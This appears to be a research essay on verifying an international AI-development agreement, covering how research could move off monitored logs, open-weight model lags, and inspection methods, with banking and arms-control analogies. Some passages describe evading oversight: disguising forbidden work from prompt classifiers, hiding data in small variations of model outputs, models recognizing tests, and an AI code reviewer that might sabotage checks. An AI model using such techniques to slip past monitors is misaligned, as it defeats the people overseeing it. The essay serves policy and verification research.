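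The same critic thought that hidden projects would be less dangerous than Plan A assumes, partly because chips tend to break after about five years. A project that needs a decade would have to replace all its chips at least once, under an agreement that tracks new ones. That would be difficult for a secret data center, but much less so for someone with a few workstations, who can replace them with ordinary consumer hardware.

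Plan A also assumes that a covert project could not easily use the best legal AI systems for its research, because inspectors would monitor what people asked them to do. The staff route is a way around this monitoring. If a legal agent's ordinary-looking advice reached a covert project's engineers, the project would no longer have to rely on its own models for ideas, and Plan A's estimate of its progress would be too slow. Its shortage of chips would still hold it back. By Greenblatt's formula, a project with one two-hundredth of the computing would need about 76 times as much effective labor to keep up, and engineers writing code by hand would supply only a small part of that.

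## How long would the slowdown last?

An evader with a small machine is slow partly because the machine runs a much weaker model than data centers do. The models that small machines can run improve every few months, so an estimate of the slowdown may be wrong a year later.

### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that can run on a single gaming GPU perform about as well as the best models anywhere did 6 to 12 months earlier. The GPU was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost less than $2,500.

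Epoch worked out how large a model the card could hold. The memory has to fit the parameters, at slightly more than half a byte each, plus the text the model is processing and some software overhead. This gave a limit of about 40 billion parameters, or 27 billion on the older RTX 4090. Epoch then fitted one line to the scores of the best open models below the limit and another to the scores of the best models of any size. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

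| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena, where users compare answers | 12.4 |

Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The LM Arena figure is consistent with this, although small models were improving faster on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

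The limit of 40 billion parameters also holds only for short texts. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, and keeping track of them takes about 15 GB of memory instead of 6 or 7. By Epoch's formula, the card would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware. Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, allows a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9 on the index. OpenAI's o3 passed that level ten months earlier, in April 2025. The score's margin of error could change this lag by several months.

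One forecast implies a longer delay. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that models running on a single RTX 5090 gaming card would match the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 is roughly level with GPT-5.4, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. On that forecast, models on a gaming card would trail the frontier by about 20 months, though Osman called his forecast conservative.

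### Larger open-weight models

A group with several data-center chips can run much larger models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before a given date a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap grows every day until the next open release. Closed laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

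Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 550 GB, which fits in the memory of eight H100s. A cluster that Scher considers effectively undetectable can therefore already run a model about six months behind the frontier, though the compression may make it less accurate. Those chips could not run experiments at the same time.

Other measures mostly put open models four to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in early 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer gap for cybersecurity skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Open models tend to lag further on secret test questions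 than on public ones, which suggests that some of their developers train for the public tests.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by the length of tasks they can complete, and puts it at 4.4 months. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, the gap would close in less than a year. But Epoch's estimates of the gap rose slightly, so a stable gap of several months is a safer assumption.

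### The falling cost of a fixed ability

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a range of 9- to 900-fold, depending on the score. Some of this comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, which don't help somebody with a fixed number of chips. Better algorithms do help, because they let the same machine run a more capable model.

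Memory is a more direct measure for a small machine. Osman says in the AI Engineer talk that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beats a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from a year and a half earlier. If he is right, the memory needed for a given ability fell 15-fold in that time, or about sixfold a year. This is only one comparison, but it shows why a laptop's memory is a weak long-term limit.

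### Trailing the frontier and being useful

A laptop model could stay exactly a year behind the frontier and still become good enough to do useful AI research, because the frontier keeps advancing. The lag alone is therefore not enough to predict when offline models will reach that point. Epoch's index has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since late 2024, so if the lag stays constant, offline models also gain about 14 points a year.

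In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced the first model that could build sophisticated, complete cyberattacks by itself, and restricted access so that defenders could prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had a similar ability five months later. Closed models had improved in the meantime, but that did little to help people whose software GLM-5.3 could now attack.

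The lag still matters under an agreement like Plan A, where logged agents keep improving and an evader loses speed relative to them. Under a halt, nobody legally runs agents that advance the frontier, so a violator gains whenever an offline model beats unaided people. The lag would also become misleading, because if the frontier stopped in December 2026 and small models kept improving, it would shrink to zero whether or not the frontier models were good enough to do research.

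Local models have become able to run coding agents on progressively smaller hardware. Osman says that in mid-2025 no model on local hardware could do this successfully. The first one that could needed four gaming cards or one professional card, and by 2026 a single gaming card was enough. *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (2026) reports the same change for laptops, but its test only requires the model to move some lines of code into a new function without breaking the program.

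Choosing good experiments is much harder, and even the largest models may not do it reliably. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An offline model that matched them would probably speed up a research team without replacing it.

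### What an agreement would change

Epoch AI gives three main reasons why small models have improved quickly: open developers have scaled up their training about as fast as closed ones, small models have learned from the outputs of larger ones (distillation), and consumer GPUs have gained memory. An agreement would affect each differently.

MIRI's draft would stop large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all leading open-weight models when they came out, each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft's limit is 10^24 FLOP, so all three would have been illegal. Its research restrictions would also reduce the supply of published methods. Scher suggests reviewing permitted research before publication and preventing the spread of models that can do AI research.

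Distillation would be harder to stop, because people could still collect answers from existing large models. Consumer GPUs would keep improving unless the agreement covered them too. The 2026 memory shortage hinders small machines for now, but it could end while the agreement is in force.

No agreement can recall models that people have already downloaded. The weights of the top open models take up about 1 TB, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive. Violators will therefore always be able to use a model at least as good as the best open model available when the agreement begins, and that model will be better with every month that negotiations are delayed.

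Plan A would slow these trends less than a halt would, because researchers would keep sharing their algorithms.

### When small machines can train dangerous models

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, which inspectors can hope to find, but the finished model can run on only a few. He therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model, a category that includes models that could substantially help develop a directly harmful one.

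After that point, even an honest government could not prove that it had deleted the model. Ordinary training leaves copies and saved versions on many chips. Tamper-proof training logs would not prove that no copies remained, because someone could still extract the weights through physical side effects of the hardware, such as its power use. This would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

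Better algorithms create a second problem by reducing the computing that training requires. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and Epoch AI puts it at about sixfold. He argues that if this trend continued until a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model, limits on computing would probably become infeasible. Subverted monitoring equipment can be replaced, but he classes the loss of control through algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a published method.

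*Introducing Plan A* raises the same concern about "academic-grade hardware". Once a few scattered supercomputers were enough, neither side could trust that the other had none. Modest steps could slow the trend, but stopping it might take authoritarian-seeming measures or a general slowdown of the economy. Plan A's answer is to finish, within a few decades, the work the agreement exists for. Barnett would restrict the research itself and start tracking chips now.

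Eight H100s would need about 6,000 years to train Grok 4 with the methods its developers used. The table gives rough estimates of how long it would take, at different rates of algorithmic progress, before they could train an equally capable model in one year. The last two rows lower Epoch's rate to reflect Scher's guess that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. They use Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 if computing stays the same.

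| Assumption | Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until eight H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|
| High estimate cited by Barnett | 60-fold | 2 |
| Epoch AI | 6-fold | 5 |
| Low estimate cited by Barnett | 3-fold | 8 |
| Epoch's rate, effort cut to 10% | 1.7-fold | 17 |
| Epoch's rate, effort cut to 1% | 1.15-fold | 61 |

The estimates in the first three rows are probably too short. They apply rates measured on large training runs to very small ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements give much smaller gains at small scale. The last two rows ignore the chips that researchers would also lose under a ban, and that loss would slow the researchers further. Grok 4 is an old model, and a dangerous one might need far more computing than it did.

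The computing used for frontier training runs has also grown, by about fivefold a year, and Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year. This growth helps keep small machines behind while the race continues. A halt would stop the growth, so it would no longer add to the gap.

A violator with enough money does not have to wait for better algorithms. MIRI reports that less than $4 billion of hardware, spread over clusters too small to trigger monitoring, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

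### When an offline machine might match a late-2026 model

Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on December 3, 2026, by Raschka's measure. Suppose a small offline machine would match it after D months if current trends continued. An agreement takes effect after s months and reduces the pace of progress in small models to a fraction q of what it was. If D is longer than s, the machine then catches up after

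T = s + (D − s) / q

months. The table assumes that the agreement begins in June 2027, so s is 6. The same formula for research effort gives q = 0.28 if effort falls to 10%, and 0.08 if it falls to 1%.

| Delay under current trends | No agreement | Effort falls to 10% | Effort falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | June 2027 | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| 12 months | December 2027 | March 2029 | September 2033 |
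| 24 months | December 2028 | October 2032 | April 2046 |

The uncertainty about the delay moves the date by only 18 months without an agreement, but by more than five years with one, or almost 19 years if nearly all research stops. If the delay is six months, the agreement starts too late to affect this model. Starting it a few months earlier would help much more than enforcing it more strictly.

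The slowdown could easily end before the later dates. Catching up with a known model is usually easier than advancing the frontier, and employees who built Fable 5.2 would remember how they did it. Anyone who already had its weights, or stole them, would need only enough chips to run it.

An offline machine would have few chips for experiments even if its model matched Fable 5.2, and a better model would make up for that only if it could learn more from each experiment.

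## What traces would moved work leave, and what could inspectors do?

Off-log work is most useful when its results are used on a large monitored cluster. A training method that a researcher finds on her office workstation makes a small model only slightly better, but in a frontier training run it might save weeks of computing on a hundred thousand chips, so she will eventually want to submit code that contains it. Engineers who carry out an agent's plan by hand run their tests on monitored chips from the start.

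Inspectors can learn something about off-log work without watching it. They can examine the code that reaches the cluster, what people ask the logged agents, how the staff work and how good the finished models are.

### Reviewing training code for methods with no known origin

Scher proposes that inspectors review the training that runs on monitored clusters and look for new methods. The review is meant to catch a violator who does forbidden research on a small secret cluster but needs a large declared one for the final training.

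1. The cluster's owner submits each training job to the inspectors, with all the code it uses.
2. A reviewer, probably an AI system, works out which methods the code contains, such as the model's architecture, the optimizer and the way the job splits its work among chips.
3. The reviewer compares these with the methods that people already knew.
4. If a method is new, the reviewer judges whether it matters for frontier AI. A new file format probably doesn't, but a new optimizer does.
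5. The inspectors receive only the finding, for example that the code contains a new training algorithm, and can then demand an explanation.

The attested log helps here by proving that the code the owner submitted is the code the chips ran.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a new and relevant method is evidence of a violation wherever the research happened. Under Plan A, the inspector would have to check whether the records contain a believable history for each new method. Most ideas fail, and a company that logs its research will have recorded the failures. If ideas work 2% of the time, as Shazeer guessed, the chance that three in a row work is one in 125,000. But researchers also copy methods from papers, bring them from earlier jobs and try things out on ordinary workstations, which an agreement might allow, so a missing history would justify questions but little more.

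Scher leaves open whether review should cover all training or only runs above some threshold, such as the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts to require monitoring. Eight H100s need about six weeks for a run of that size, but a cluster of 10,000 needs about 50 minutes. If review started at that threshold, a company with the larger cluster could test almost 30 methods a day in runs just below it and submit none of them.

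Scher is clear that the main limit of the review is that reviewers never see a method that a violator develops and uses only on hidden machines. The review can still deny such a violator the largest data centers in the world. Under a halt, someone with a promising method and eight H100s would then have to assemble a secret cluster big enough to make use of it, which is much easier to find than a few workstations.

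The review would also miss improvements that involve no new method. The corrections and adjusted settings that Karpathy's agent found would probably look like ordinary engineering to a reviewer. Better training data may leave no trace in the code. Scher suggests logging and reviewing the data separately, perhaps with limits on how much of it AI may write. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a developer used to train a model, but these need more work. Nobody has a good definition of a forbidden improvement in data, either.

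A less intrusive check is to monitor only a chip's memory use and power consumption. MIRI summarizes work by Rahman and Tajdari on a classifier that uses these measurements to detect training, without reading anything on the chip. If a treaty allowed a cluster to run finished models but not to train new ones, this classifier could flag the engineers' test runs. It would be of little use under Plan A, where the same cluster legally trains models every day.

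### Reading what people ask the agents

On the staff route, the agent's plan is already in the log, so somebody has to recognize it. Scher suggests automated classifiers that read every prompt, tool call and answer, which would catch an agent that designs a forbidden experiment in plain terms. He warns that users or the models themselves might disguise the work, much as people already get around AI companies' filters. Since running a finished model takes few chips, he thinks this measure would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters, but a model on a private workstation has no classifier attached.

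Even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents handle a million sessions a day and ten of them involve forbidden research. A classifier that catches 90% of the forbidden sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag nine real cases and about 1,000 innocent ones. Human reviewers would have to read every flagged session, and fewer than one in a hundred would be a violation. The people wrongly flagged would include safety researchers, students and programmers who asked how a training algorithm works.

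An inspector could compare the log with the cluster's job records. If an agent's report ranks ten experiments and an engineer submits three of them by hand over the following month, the match is fairly strong evidence that she is working from the report. Under a ban, this helps show that the report was more than idle curiosity. Under Plan A, or an agreement that restricted only automated research, it would show how much of the supposedly human work came from an agent. The comparison fails if the experiments run outside the cluster.

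Logged text may also leave out part of a model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A blunter option is to let monitored chips run only approved models, chosen because they cannot do restricted research. The agent could not then write the plan. Scher points out that nobody can yet show reliably that a model lacks an ability. Ordinary users would also lose a great deal, because a model that is good at writing software is probably somewhat useful for AI research.

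### Plans filed in advance

Scher also suggests that organizations with a high risk of doing restricted research register their plans with the inspectors before starting. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse. A company that skipped registration has already broken a rule, whatever the research was about, while one that registered can blame the inspectors for misjudging its project.

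The register would be most useful against off-log work once the results turn up in a code review. If the review finds a new optimizer and nobody registered a project on optimizers, the company can't easily pass it off as a product of approved research. But the register won't list a project that its owners never meant to declare, and even an honest researcher can struggle to predict what a study will lead to.

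Registration fits poorly with how AI research works. An agent running five-minute experiments chooses each change after seeing the last result, so researchers could register only a general aim, such as "improve training efficiency", which would cover almost anything. A stricter rule would slow lawful research and require every scientist to show unpublished ideas to officials who might come from a rival country.

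Two cheaper measures rely on people inside the organization. First, the organization keeps meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs, and hands over whichever ones the inspectors select. Second, at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. Scher expects the statements to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They might work against an ordinary company that had a few engineers quietly implementing an agent's plan, because the company would have to find five people willing to sign a false statement or hide the project from five people who would ask about it.

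### Watching the people

The most direct way to counter the staff route is to log the staff's work too. Scher lists monitoring software on work devices, full-time auditors inside the company and secure workplaces where people can't bring personal devices. An engineer who writes a training script by hand on a monitored device leaves a record of each version. In a secure workplace, she also has no personal laptop on which to run an open-weight model. These measures would probably do more than any others to close both routes at a declared company.

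Inspections would cover only the workplaces of declared organizations. An engineer can still think about an experiment on the train or run a small model at home, and people outside those organizations would face no monitoring. To cover these cases, an agreement would have to treat tens of thousands of researchers as suspects in their private lives, or tens of millions of people if it included all software engineers.

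Scher warns of security leaks and says bad actors could misuse mechanisms like these for political repression, wider surveillance or suppression of legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also apply them badly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises similar concerns: careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. One of its safeguards is to cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. This protects universities, startups and hobbyists, but it also puts almost everything in the small-machine route out of scope, and an agreement that required records of work on laptops would lose the privacy this limit provides.

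Academic computer science would change more than corporate research, because companies already have locked offices and security software, while university groups have students, visitors and shared machines. Scher notes that some academic work happens in semi-public code repositories, a practice that would have to change for high-risk work.

### Recording what enters and leaves the building

The traffic records that Cankaya and colleagues propose would show when moved work enters or leaves the data center. Their taps hash and timestamp traffic in both directions. If a researcher sends in a training script containing a new method developed on her workstation, the records show when it arrived. An inspector could later demand the matching data, have the secure facility check it, and learn that the method arrived finished on a particular morning, with no earlier work on it inside the data center.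 The same check would work for a plan sent out to the engineers.

But the design mainly defends against large results, such as the weights of a secretly trained model, leaving the building unnoticed. Ideas are far smaller, and a 5,000-word plan of about 30 KB can leave openly as the answer to somebody's question. The tap records that the plan left but can't record what people do with it.

Hidden messages are a further problem. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could, in the worst case, conceal about 40 million bits a second in small variations in its models' answers. That would be enough to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. They expect most of this capacity to disappear if inspectors can re-run the models and get exactly the same answers. According to MIRI's summary, a newer paper by Cankaya found that such exact re-runs are possible when the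 inspector knows the details of the setup. The earlier paper sets no limit on hidden information coming in, because users can write whatever they like.

This design keeps the company's secrets fairly safe, since the inspector receives only hashes. Users are more exposed, because the company has to keep the full traffic for as long as the agreement requires, and that could include every conversation people have with its models. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storage would cost a negligible fraction of what a modern data center costs. The archive would still be a tempting target for thieves and police, even though hardly any of it would relate to AI research.

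### Models that improve without explanation

Inspectors could also test the finished models instead of examining the research. If an agreement freezes computing and algorithms, models should stop improving, so Scher proposes that outside testers look for gains that nothing declared can explain. This would work equally well whether a method was developed by an agent, by an engineer or on a laptop. It also requires little intrusion, because the testers need access to the model but not to anyone's notes or devices.

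It is hard to know how good a model should be. Scher notes that researchers can't yet predict well how changes in training affect a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Scores can also rise for innocent reasons. The Locus program, for example, raised Claude Opus 5's score on PostTrainBench without changing the model. Scher concludes that such tests can only show where to investigate.

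Modest evasion would be especially hard to detect. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only narrow the company's recent acceleration to between 1.1-fold and 2.9-fold. The off-log routes in the earlier calculation would make research 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast as it would be with unaided people, and that uncertainty could easily hide a speedup of this size. Under a halt it would be easier to notice, because the expected rate of improvement is close to zero and small gains would add up over several years. But testers would still miss those gains in any model its owners kept secret.

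### How ready the measures are

Most of the measures resemble something that companies or governments already do for another purpose.

| Measure | Closest existing practice | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Review of training code | AI tools that check code for bugs and security flaws | Evidence that they recognize new training methods, and proof that every job goes through them |
| Review of prompts and answers | AI companies' own classifiers against misuse | Proof to outsiders that the classifiers cover all the chips |
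| Registered research plans | Ethics boards and registration of drug trials | A much faster process |
| Monitored devices and workplaces | Corporate security software and secure rooms for classified work | Acceptance of outside inspectors who oversee them |
| Records of a facility's traffic | Network taps in financial regulation and military networks | A working demonstration of the whole system |
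| Tests for unexplained gains | Outside evaluations of new models | A way to predict how good a model should be |

Scher notes that an AI system that checks code for violations must resist manipulation, must not sabotage the checks and must be good at the job. An inspector would need some reason to believe all this about a model that a competitor may have built.

Work on the hardware has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot with network taps and re-run computations on one rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the protections and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo's business is building such systems, so it has reason to be optimistic. Both setups are also far smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips.

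Baker and colleagues expect that monitoring built into or attached to chips could be circumvented until the technology improves substantially. Whistleblower programs and interviews, the measures that best catch off-log work, could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, so they would be ready before the log itself. In the first years of an agreement, inspectors might therefore have to rely more on what people tell them than on logs.

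### When banks had to keep records

Financial firms have decades of experience with rules like these. US law requires many of them to keep their business messages and produce them on request. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has called these records "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with the securities laws, as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off Channel Communications*. The industry uses "off-channel" for business messages that employees send through personal phones and apps, where the firm keeps no copy.

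The largest wave of cases started by chance. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, was investigating some of JPMorgan's trades and had demanded certain messages from the bank. According to the CFTC, messages from a third party then revealed that the bank's traders had been using personal texts and WhatsApp, including for some messages the bank should have handed over. When the agency raised this, JPMorgan said it knew the practice was widespread and longstanding.

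Shearman's *SEC And CFTC Bring 200 Million Settled Action Against Financial Institution* says that JPMorgan monitored approved channels and told employees not to use others, but employees used them anyway from at least July 2015 to November 2020. The SEC's order, quoted by NYU Law, found the failures throughout the firm, "including those at senior levels". JPMorgan admitted the facts and paid the SEC $125 million of the $200 million total, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021).

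Other firms had the same habit. PLANADVISER reports that the SEC charged 16 firms in 2022, including several of the country's largest investment banks, then 10 in 2023 and 26 in August 2024. The last group agreed to pay $392.75 million together. A separate group of 16 paid $81 million, according to Dodd Frank Update, and A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines* describes another 12. In all, the SEC brought 95 actions from fiscal year 2022 onward and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action, according to the agency's statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

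The 26 firms charged in August 2024 had to hire independent consultants to review their policies. Three that had reported themselves paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million, according to Seward & Kissel. The other 23 paid an average of $16.6 million. Firm size may explain part of the difference, but the SEC did give credit for coming forward. These figures cover only penalties, so they don't show how many bankers stopped texting.

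In April 2026, under new leadership, the SEC reversed its position on the cases. It said they had identified no direct harm to investors and called them "a misallocation of Commission resources", as quoted in Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*. It also said it had refocused on fraud. By July it was considering changes to the recordkeeping rules for brokers, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

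### Google's unsaved chats

Google's case was different because, since 2008, the company's own system had deleted employees' internal chats after 24 hours unless somebody chose to save them. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolized search, and wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'* reports that he imposed no sanctions because he could decide the case without assuming anything about the missing chats.

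In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over its advertising technology and described a "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. A third judge, James Donato, had told a jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt the company. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes a motion by states suing Google. The motion alleges that staff training recommended unsaved chats over email because Google did not retain the chats, and that employees under a duty to preserve evidence had to decide for themselves, message by message, what to keep.

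### What carries over to AI research

The bank cases show that a written rule and a monitored official channel can coexist for years with a large unofficial channel, even in an industry used to inspection. At JPMorgan, the use of unofficial channels went on for more than five years. Managers at several banks took part, which weakens the assumption that managers at AI companies would stop off-log work if they knew about it.

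Regulators found JPMorgan's messages because every message has a recipient, who may keep a copy. Work moved to human staff also involves recipients, since engineers talk to each other and send jobs to a cluster. But when a researcher works alone with a model on her workstation, nobody else has a copy of the conversation. A demand for other people's records would turn up nothing until she uses the result somewhere inspectors can see it.

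The motive is different as well. Bankers texted clients mostly because it was easier, and many made little effort to hide it. Moving AI research off the log usually makes it slower, so a company would need some other reason to do it. But if logged work requires registration, approvals and monitored rooms, a private laptop may become the easier way to try a harmless idea. Honest researchers would then often commit small violations, and an inspector who found an unlogged experiment would have little idea whether it belonged to a secret project.

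The courts ruled against Google despite the missing records because they had plenty of other evidence. Inspectors of AI research might have very little other evidence. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear nonproliferation does, or make the refusal itself a violation. Either approach would discourage a declared company from deleting its logs, but inspectors couldn't apply it to work that was never logged, on a machine they didn't know about.

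Support for such penalties could also fade. An unlogged experiment on a small model causes no immediate harm, just as the SEC later found no direct harm from the missing messages. After an election, a government might become less willing to fine its own leading AI companies for recordkeeping failures, and its treaty partners would notice the change.

The comparison is weakest for a covert state project. The SEC and the CFTC could demand documents from firms and their trading partners, and the firms had licenses and reputations to protect. A government that hides its own research faces no such authority at home, can choose discreet staff and can keep them off commercial networks. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the main ways of finding such projects.

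## Does the slowdown make evasion not worth attempting?

Even good inspections would miss some off-log work, so negotiators have to decide how much undetected cheating an agreement can withstand. In nuclear arms control, where this question is decades old, the answer depends on how quickly a violation becomes dangerous, so the evader's loss of speed matters.

### How much cheating is tolerable

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. In a speech a week later, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, admitted that the Soviets might be able to hide some (preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring*, 1988). Nitze considered verification effective if the United States would notice any militarily significant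 violation in time to respond. A few hidden missiles would not be significant, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them unnoticed. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that he told the Senate the Soviets could keep a significant secret force only "at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability".

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs, sets numerical targets based on a similar idea. It aims to promptly detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month if the plutonium is close to usable form.

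AI research has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold. Suppose negotiators set one at the amount of progress that fully logged agents could make in a year. At the retained speeds estimated earlier, an evader would need 4.3 years instead of one to reach it using human staff, or 2.6 years by combining a logged agent's designs with offline coding and analysis. Inspectors would have the extra time to find the project. By either nuclear standard, cheating that would be unacceptable at full speed could be tolerable at these slower speeds.

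But slow cheating adds up. Ten unlogged experiments on a workstation would hardly matter, but several hundred might produce a real advance. Secretary of State James Baker extended Nitze's standard in 1992, wanting inspectors to also detect patterns of marginal violations, even if these posed no immediate risk (Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). The amount of hidden computing that matters could also shrink over time. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same chips can do far more. A hidden cluster that is harmless when an agreement begins could then be dangerous five years later.

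The INF Treaty's record is mixed. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles under inspection. In 1990 the United States learned of another 72, which the Soviets had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. It found out only because East Germany announced that it was destroying its share. Hafemeister considers the six other violations in the official record militarily insignificant and attributes most of them to sloppiness and disagreements about procedure.

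People also disagreed about which violations were significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations were often significant, citing a missile-tracking radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke a different treaty. Hafemeister agrees that the radar was a clear violation but thinks it would not have helped to shoot down American missiles. Early detection is also of little use if nobody acts on it. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that the United States had detected the violations and then argued at length about what to do.

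Unlike hidden missiles, which become less reliable every year they go untested, hidden research doesn't degrade, and this helps the evader. A training method written in a notebook may become obsolete, but only if other people keep making progress.

### The evader's calculation

If inspectors have a chance d of discovering a project in any given year, and the project takes T years, it stays hidden until the end with probability

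S = (1 − d)^T.

Suppose success is worth G to the evader and discovery costs L. The project is worth attempting, on average, only if S × G is greater than (1 − S) × L, or

G / L > (1 − S) / S.

The table applies this to a project that would take fully logged agents one year, with a 20% chance of discovery each year.

| How the work gets done | Retained speed | Years needed | Chance of staying hidden | Smallest G / L that makes it worthwhile |
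|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at full speed | 100% | 1 | 80% | 0.25 |
| Logged design, offline coding and analysis | 38% | 2.6 | 56% | 0.79 |
| Small-machine route | 32% | 3.1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Staff route | 23% | 4.3 | 38% | 1.6 |
| People without AI | 20% | 5 | 33% | 2.1 |

An evader who can work at full speed should take the risk even if the loss from discovery would be four times the gain from success. On the staff route, the gain has to be 1.6 times the loss to justify the risk. The slowdown therefore raises the required gain more than sixfold.

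The first row is a reference point that few evaders could achieve. A company that ran forbidden research on logged agents for a year would probably face a risk much higher than 20%, because the log would contain everything. Only somebody with a hidden data center could work at full speed without leaving that record.

The calculation also assumes that a project that stays hidden always succeeds. If it succeeds only half the time, the required prize doubles, which for the staff route makes it 3.2 times the loss. The prize might also lose value while the evader works, because other people could discover the same method, and this affects slow projects most. If the prize loses 20% of its value a year, the staff route needs an initial prize 4.2 times the loss, while a full-speed project needs one 0.31 times the loss.

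Weak enforcement, by contrast, lowers the prize required to make evasion worth attempting. If half of the discovered violators escape punishment, the expected loss halves, and so does the required prize. For the staff route, it falls from 1.6 to 0.8, about the same as the combined route requires when punishment is certain.

### A slower project may also be quieter

These figures assume that every route carries the same yearly risk of discovery, which is unlikely. A hidden data center needs electricity, cooling, deliveries and a large staff, while a researcher with a workstation needs only an office. If the yearly risk on the staff route were 5% instead of 20%, the 4.3-year project would have about an 80% chance of staying hidden, the same as the one-year project at 20%. The required prize would fall back to 0.25 times the loss, so the slowdown would no longer be a deterrent.

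The yearly risk at which this happens is easy to calculate. If R is the retained speed, a slow project is as safe overall as a fast one when

d(slow) = 1 − (1 − d(fast))^R.

If the fast project's risk is 20% a year, the slow project has the same total risk at 5.0% a year on the staff route, 6.9% on the small-machine route and 8.1% on the combined route. Below those rates, the slow project is safer despite the extra years.

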